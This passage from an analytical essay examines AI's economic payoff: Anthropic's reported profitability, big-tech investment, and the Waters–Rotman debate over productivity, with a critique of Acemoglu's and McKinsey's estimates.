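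The evidence since then favours Waters on usefulness and is less clear on cost. According to figures Willison quoted, Anthropic expected to make a profit in the third quarter of 2026, on the same basis it had used to declare the second quarter profitable. It had told investors that 6,000 customers each spent at least $100,000 a year. A leading developer can apparently charge enough to cover its costs, at least as it counts them. But the FT report was mainly about customers preferring cheaper tools to Anthropic's best model, so price evidently still limits use of the most capable systems.

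The spending did not slow down either. In *15 February 2026*, Evans (2026) put the four big platform companies' investment plans for the year at $650bn. Investors worried that this money would never pay off, but they were also selling shares in software firms, and then in property services, for fear that AI would take over those businesses. Both fears can make sense if AI destroys the profits of existing companies while competition keeps its developers from making much themselves. Waters's bubble column did not cover this possibility because it concentrated on whether the technology would work well enough and cheaply enough.

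### The exchange with David Rotman

In an exchange published in December 2025, Waters debated jobs and productivity with David Rotman, editor at large of MIT Technology Review. Waters wrote first, Rotman replied, and Waters added a short response.

Waters began by saying that coding assistants had transformed the work of software developers, but most businesses had gained little from AI. He cited a widely reported MIT study which found that 95 per cent of generative AI projects had produced no return. That figure deserves some caution, because the researchers relied on public reports of AI projects, interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 managers, and they looked for a measurable effect on profit at an early stage.

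Sceptics blamed the poor results on the technology's unreliability. Waters gave more space to another explanation, that companies need time to adapt. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had studied a similar puzzle in the early 1990s, when businesses were buying many computers but national productivity figures barely moved. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had reorganised their work. Waters expected AI to require similar changes, including better data systems and retrained staff. He noted that US productivity growth had recovered to more than 2 per cent in 2024, but would not say how much of that was due to AI.

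Rotman agreed that productivity was the most important question, but he doubted that patience would be enough. The gains from computing had faded in the mid-2000s, and productivity growth then stayed weak despite smartphones, social media and apps. Waters had mentioned the slowdown too, but Rotman emphasized it more because it shows that a popular technology can change daily life without doing much for the economy.

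He also disagreed about who was at fault, and thought it was too easy to blame businesses and badly trained workers. Following the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, he argued that AI companies were building products with little relevance to the largest parts of the economy. A factory worker might want to photograph a faulty machine and ask an AI system for advice, but models trained mostly on the internet were not much help, and big technology companies had little interest in such mundane problems. He wanted developers to make tools that helped nurses, teachers and factory workers do more. He also worried that companies blaming AI for layoffs were merely cutting costs.

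Rotman's argument seriously challenges the comparison with the 1990s. The gains should arrive eventually if companies are slow to adapt, but waiting will not help much if developers are making the wrong products. The fast growth in AI revenue since then does not show which explanation is right, because a company may pay for AI to replace staff, to help them or to keep up with competitors.

Waters replied that both of them were being cautious, and he tried to end more hopefully. He wrote that Acemoglu assumed AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, whereas the consultancy McKinsey put the share at 60 per cent and thought productivity could grow by up to 3.4 per cent a year.

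That comparison makes the optimistic case look stronger than it is. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate multiplies three numbers: the share of work that AI could affect (about 20 per cent), the part of it that companies could profitably automate within ten years (23 per cent), and the average saving in total costs on those tasks (about 14 per cent). The result is a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade. Replacing 20 per cent with McKinsey's 60 per cent triples this to about 2 per cent, still less than McKinsey's upper figure for a single year.

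Most of the difference must therefore come from other assumptions. McKinsey's 3.4 per cent was the top of a range for all automation technologies, and its estimate for generative AI alone was between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent a year. Acemoglu's figures also have a weakness. He took the savings from two studies of early systems that could do far less than current ones. One studied people using ChatGPT for writing tasks, and the other studied customer-support staff with an AI assistant. His method also leaves out most of the benefit from new kinds of work. Waters made a similar point in his response, calling any new uses that improved people's jobs a bonus, and he and Rotman agreed on this.
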